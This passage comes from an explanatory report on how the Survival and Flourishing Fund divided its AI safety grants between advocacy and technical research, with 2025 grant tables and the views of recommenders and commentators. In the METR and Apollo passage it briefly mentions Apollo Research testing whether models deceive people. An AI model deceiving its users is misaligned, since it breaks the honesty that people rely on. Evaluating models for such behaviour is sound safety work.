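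That year's discussion of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a nuclear war, shows how this could hurt an outsider. ALLFED had averaged experts' estimates of the yearly risk of war without lowering the figure as years passed peacefully. Some recommenders faulted the group for not correcting this when told. Mowshowitz agreed that it was an error, but his own estimate still made the project look well worth funding. He suspected that the panel was holding an outsider to a standard that better-known groups would also have failed. ALLFED first disputed the criticism and later revised its figures. Because it had published a calculation, critics had something specific to attack, which they wouldn't have with a group that claimed only to have "influence".

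The bias is probably worse for advocacy groups because much of their best evidence is confidential. A newcomer who has privately persuaded an official needs someone the recommender trusts to confirm it, whereas a newcomer with a good theorem can show it to a stranger.

Mowshowitz argues that donors do best where they know things others don't, since the obviously good opportunities probably already have funding. If so, relying on trusted contacts can make sense, because a personal connection provides useful information as well as bias. Conflict-of-interest rules also limit how much recommenders can help their friends. In 2021 they stopped Mowshowitz from funding Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, though he wanted to.

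He also suggested paying assistants to investigate every applicant before the recommenders began. This would give unknown groups more consideration, but he worried that it would favor whatever the assistants found easiest to assess, so that a polished list of publications might count for more than a private success in government.

### How typical is Mowshowitz?

Benjamin Todd, who sat on the 2024 Main Track, reached some of the same conclusions. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, he credits the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund with some of the bigger successes in AI policy. He calls METR perhaps the leading organization for testing AI models, and praises Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, for its work on OpenAI's o1. But he is more favorable to training programs. He thinks MATS, which pairs new safety researchers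 with mentors, has a strong record and could still make reasonable use of more money, though each extra place would probably achieve less than the last.

Todd also looked closely at who else would fund each group. More than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had stopped funding some kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, and did not fund most research on agent foundations. Todd estimated that groups Good Ventures avoided had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in the 2024 SFF round. Good Ventures funded some advocates and researchers and avoided others, so for a donor choosing between two good groups, their other sources of money could matter more than which kind of work they did. This may have changed with SFF's 2026 Main Round, for which Moskovitz is a source of funds.

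Scott Alexander has said less about how he compares applicants. In an announcement reproduced on Scene Wiki's page *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, he wrote that recent rounds had covered technical safety, policy, and keeping AI compatible with freedom and fairness, and that he expected the main track to continue this way. Applicants can infer that both advocacy and research are welcome, but he didn't explain how he would choose between them.

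Mowshowitz's account is good evidence of how little time recommenders have and what kinds of proof they see, but weaker evidence of how much the panel as a whole values advocacy. In 2024 he was one of three people on the Freedom Track and could compare notes only with the other two. Organizers had told them to give freedom some extra weight, and he raised his rankings for applicants that worked on it directly. The 2025 Main Track, by contrast, included both of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon.

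He has also described himself as unusual. In 2021 most of his colleagues thought in terms of effective altruism, which he had serious doubts about, and he felt he had largely failed to get his main worries across. One colleague said he always raised concerns that the colleague would never have anticipated. In 2024 other panelists worried that applicants' salaries were too high, while he worried that they were too low to keep good people from leaving for AI companies.

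## How much have advocacy groups received, compared with technical research?

In the 2025 round, advocacy groups received more than technical research groups by most reasonable counts. Of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended, about $10.2 million, or 30 percent, went to 15 groups that mainly try to change law, policy or public opinion. About $4.6 million, or 13 percent, went to 13 recipients that mainly do technical research. Technical research received more only under a strict definition of advocacy. For example, the four groups that concentrate on AI legislation received $3.3 million, or 10 percent.

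These shares may not hold for 2026, when the Main Round was nearly twice as large, at $63.64 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that the recommenders had much better opportunities than in earlier years and over 200 applications to consider, even after a first filter. He would have been happy for his choices to receive vastly more money than the round had.

### Sorting the 2025 grants

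The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement lists 88 recommended grants. The table counts each grant in full under the recipient's main kind of work, and the advocacy total is the sum of the first three rows.

| Main work | Recipients | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning for AI laws | AI Policy Institute $1,635,000; Center for AI Safety Action Fund $772,000; Encode $516,000; Secure AI Project $383,000 | $3.31 million | 10% |
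| Warning the public and officials about AI | MIRI $1,607,000; Palisade Research $1,133,000; CivAI $600,000; Center for Humane Technology $468,000 | $3.81 million | 11% |
| Influencing governments and other institutions directly | Foundation for American Innovation $777,000; Centre for Long-Term Resilience $565,000; Simon Institute $400,000; Effective Institutions Project $378,000; The Future Society $336,000; SaferAI $311,000; Center for AI Safety $289,000 | $3.06 million | 9% |
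| Technical research | FAR AI $919,000; Alignment in Complex Systems $706,000; Eisenstat Research Program $593,000; METR $548,000; Timaeus $276,000; John Wentworth $258,000; Agent Foundations Field Network $244,000; David Lorell $230,000; Topos Institute $220,000; James Payor $202,000; CORAL $140,000; Live Theory $128,000; a University of Toronto group $101,000 | $4.57 million | 13% |
| Training technical researchers | PIBBSS $1,014,000; MATS $289,000; AI Safety Camp $200,000 | $1.50 million | 4% |
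| Policy research | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center $1,022,000; Centre for the Governance of AI $756,000; Oxford China Policy Lab $719,000; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy $572,000; Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative $311,000 | $3.38 million | 10% |
| Everything else | 51 grants, including AI Futures Project $2,035,000; SecureDNA $1,500,000; Lightcone Infrastructure $1,311,000 | $14.72 million | 43% |

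Palisade Research is the hardest group to classify. It tests what AI models can do, such as hacking into computers, largely to show the results to policymakers and the public. If it counts as technical research, advocacy still leads by $9.0 million to $5.7 million. If, in addition, the seven groups in the third row count as policy research rather than advocacy, advocacy leads by only $6.0 million to $5.7 million.

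The technical total may be somewhat low because the last row includes small projects, such as Medronho ($564,000) and Missing Measures ($338,000), for which SFF gives no purpose beyond general support. That row also includes the round's largest recommendation, to the AI Futures Project, which fits neither category.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts the same round by cause. It assigns each organization to one or two causes based on the organization's website. For each cause, it averages a low estimate, which counts only organizations that clearly belong, and a high estimate, which counts every organization that might. It estimates that AI received about $29.4 million, or 86 percent of the total, and biosecurity about $2.6 million. The post doesn't separate advocacy from technical work. If its AI figure is right, the 15 advocacy groups received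 about 35 percent of the AI money and the 13 technical recipients about 16 percent.

Some of the difference comes from the size of the recipients. The median recommendation was $516,000 for an advocacy group and $244,000 for a technical recipient. Wentworth, Lorell and Payor are individual researchers, who can't use as much money as an organization with an office and a staff. A recommender could think very highly of all three and still recommend less money for them than for one think tank.

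Matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money from other donors, made up 28 percent of the advocacy total and 39 percent of the technical total. MIRI had to raise $1,392,000 from other donors by the end of 2025 to collect its full amount. None of the four groups that campaign for AI laws had a matching pledge. If no recipient had raised any matching money, advocacy would have received $7.3 million and technical research $2.8 million.

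### Which recommenders chose advocacy

The panels differed a great deal. The percentages below are shares of each panel's own recommendations.

| Source of the recommendation | All grants | Advocacy | Technical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97 million | $3.99 million (27%) | $1.11 million (7%) |
| Freedom Track | $13.99 million | $5.60 million (40%) | $2.16 million (15%) |
| Fairness Track | $1.80 million | $0.03 million (2%) | $0.20 million (11%) |
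| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58 million | $0.55 million (15%) | $1.10 million (31%) |

The three people on the Freedom Track, one of whom was Mowshowitz, directed more than half of the advocacy money, including $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 and $331,000 of the Secure AI Project's $383,000. The track's share of all recommended money rose from 17 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025, so Tallinn's decision to defer to these three people probably helped advocacy groups a lot. Even without the money they directed, advocacy would have received $4.6 million, against $2.4 million for technical research, and other recommenders might have filled part of the gap.

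The Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated recommender that follows the panel's average valuations, is the only large source that put more into technical research than into advocacy. Most of its technical money went to one organization, FAR AI, which got $676,000 of its $919,000 from this source. Apart from FAR AI, the recommender gave slightly more to advocacy, so its totals are weak evidence that the whole panel likes research while advocacy relies on a few enthusiasts. Technical groups can also depend on a few enthusiasts. For example, the Freedom Track supplied $689,000 of the $706,000 for Alignment in Complex Systems.

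A single organization's figures can be misleading. For example, MIRI got $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. These differences may overstate disagreement about MIRI's campaign for a halt to superintelligence, because MIRI's two leaders held two of the six Main Track seats and could not fund their own organization. The simulated recommender also allocates money in turn with everyone else. Once the Freedom Track had given MIRI a large sum, the panel may, on average, have valued MIRI's next dollar less than other applicants'.

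Palisade had broader support, with $477,000 from the Main Track, $441,000 from the Freedom Track and $216,000 from the simulated recommender. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and promotes regulation, got $958,000 from the Main Track and $584,000 from the Freedom Track. So at least some advocacy groups appealed to people on both big panels.

### Did speculators like advocacy more?

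Speculators sometimes gave an organization more than the recommenders later recommended. In 2025 the excess totaled about $590,000, and nearly half of it went to two advocacy groups. The Center for AI Safety received $434,000 in speculation grants against a recommendation of $289,000, and the Secure AI Project received $520,000 against a recommendation of $383,000.

This is weak evidence that speculators and recommenders disagreed about advocacy. The largest excess, $150,000, was at the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, and another $120,000 was at the Vitalism Charity Project, which campaigns for longer lives. The Center for AI Safety's excess also disappears if one includes its Action Fund, since the two together had $719,000 in speculation grants and $1,061,000 in recommendations. The recommenders may just have preferred to support the Center's lobbying arm.

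Speculation grants equaled 24 percent of the eventual recommendations across all 15 advocacy groups and 25 percent across the technical recipients. Speculators therefore seem to have treated the two kinds of work similarly, at least among applicants that received a recommendation. The figures don't show how many advocacy groups speculators turned away.

### What the recommenders would have funded next

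SFF's recommended funding for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund fell from $1,621,000 in 2024 to $772,000 in 2025. The Main Track's part of that fell from $1,508,000 to $445,000. The panel and the competition also changed between the two years.

To inform other donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how the 2025 recommenders would have allocated another $5 million or $15 million. With the larger sum, the Action Fund would have received $840,000 more, for a total of $1,612,000, almost exactly its 2024 amount. The recommenders evidently still thought it could use the money well but preferred to fund other things first.

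The simulation used Tallinn's existing preferences among the recommenders for the first $5 million and divided the other $10 million among them in proportion to those preferences. SFF left out most small additions. These are some of the results:

| Organization | Recommended in 2025 | Added with $5 million more | Added with $15 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
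| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| Center for Humane Technology | $468,000 | $110,000 | $440,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $383,000 | $110,000 | $220,000 |
| Encode | $516,000 | $50,000 | $170,000 |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |

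Advocacy groups would have received about 29 percent of the listed additions from the extra $15 million, almost the same as their share of the actual round. Technical research would have risen from 13 percent to roughly 21 percent, mostly because of METR. METR's modest amount in the actual round may partly reflect a judgement, like Mowshowitz's in 2024, that other donors would fund it.

The AI Policy Institute would have gained less than $100,000 from the extra $15 million, so its $1,635,000 seems to have covered nearly everything the recommenders wanted it to have. The simulation therefore doesn't suggest that the panel had a large backlog of advocacy groups it preferred to everything else, or that advocacy had run out of uses for money.

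### Protest groups

Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, appears in the 2025 recommendations or in the list of further opportunities. The recommendations add up to SFF's announced total, so there was no large unlisted grant to either group.

The recommenders did not necessarily reject these groups, which may not have applied, may have failed to get a speculation grant, or may not have met the legal requirements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that it will not share its evaluations more widely without their permission, so outsiders can't tell whether a group was rejected or never applied.

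MIRI, which openly demands an international halt, was the third-largest recipient of the round, so wanting a halt did not disqualify an applicant. If recommenders considered protest groups and turned them down, they may have objected to the method or the particular group rather than the goal.

### Do donors underfund advocacy?

In 2025, Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about how to choose charities, reviewed 34 areas of AI safety work and 77 organizations for the research group Rethink Priorities. He concluded that donors neglect communication and advocacy to get specific policies adopted. This is a narrower claim than that donors neglect policy work in general, because a think tank can publish many policy recommendations without anyone trying to get a bill passed.

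SFF's 2025 grants give this distinction some support. The four groups that campaign for AI laws received $3.31 million, slightly less than the $3.38 million for the five policy research groups in the table. But all fifteen advocacy groups together received three times as much as the policy research groups.

In comments on the funding site Manifund in about 2024, Dickens gave two reasons for preferring public advocacy to technical research on AI alignment. Research already had more money, and he thought it unlikely to succeed in time. He added that well-run advocacy aimed at policymakers might be better still. His doubt that research will succeed in time matters more than the funding gap, because research that comes too late is a poor use of money even if few people fund it. Someone more hopeful about alignment research could accept all of his figures on neglect and still fund it, since a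 well-funded field may be worth adding to.

Dickens's own giving reflects these views. His top candidates in *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) included PauseAI US and the AI Safety and Governance Fund. In the comments, a grant investigator at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, pointed out that the funder had recently recommended a grant to Palisade, another of his top five. Dickens also accepted that, as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy had not explicitly ruled out any strategy for reducing the risk. The grant is some evidence against the idea that large funders avoid advocacy altogether, though one grant doesn't show that they give it enough.

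The dispute grew sharper when the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules, closed in 2025. Critics argued that funders connected to effective altruism are good at choosing causes but worse than traditional foundations at choosing grants within them. On this view, advocacy suffers because its evaluators lack the right expertise, even if they are willing to fund it.

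One group's closure could mean that donors undervalue lobbying, or that they liked lobbying but thought other groups did it better. SFF's record for that year fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, because its recommenders put $3.3 million into four organizations working for AI legislation. Still, a donor who wanted several competing groups in Washington might consider the loss of one a failure.

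Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, defends grantmakers' record by crediting organizations such as Coefficient Giving with starting valuable groups and careers that wouldn't have existed otherwise. This is a better response to a general charge of incompetence than to Dickens, since a funder can start many good organizations but too few that do advocacy. Hazell also estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. With so few grantmakers, a shared blind spot about politics could affect much of the field's funding.

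The $10.2 million SFF recommended for advocacy in 2025 was about 2.5 percent of what Coefficient Giving reportedly gave to AI safety that year. Coefficient's choices therefore affect the overall balance far more than SFF's do, so SFF's figures alone can't show whether the field spends too little on advocacy.

New donors could change that balance. Mowshowitz expects people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public to donate a lot of money, and he fears much of it will go by default to "legible, safe choices". That would probably hurt advocacy groups, whose evidence is often private, more than research groups. He hopes some of these donors will instead use Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that runs its own version of the S-process and planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Its evaluators can ignore applications outside their interests, so an advocacy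 group will depend even more on finding an evaluator who wants to fund advocacy.
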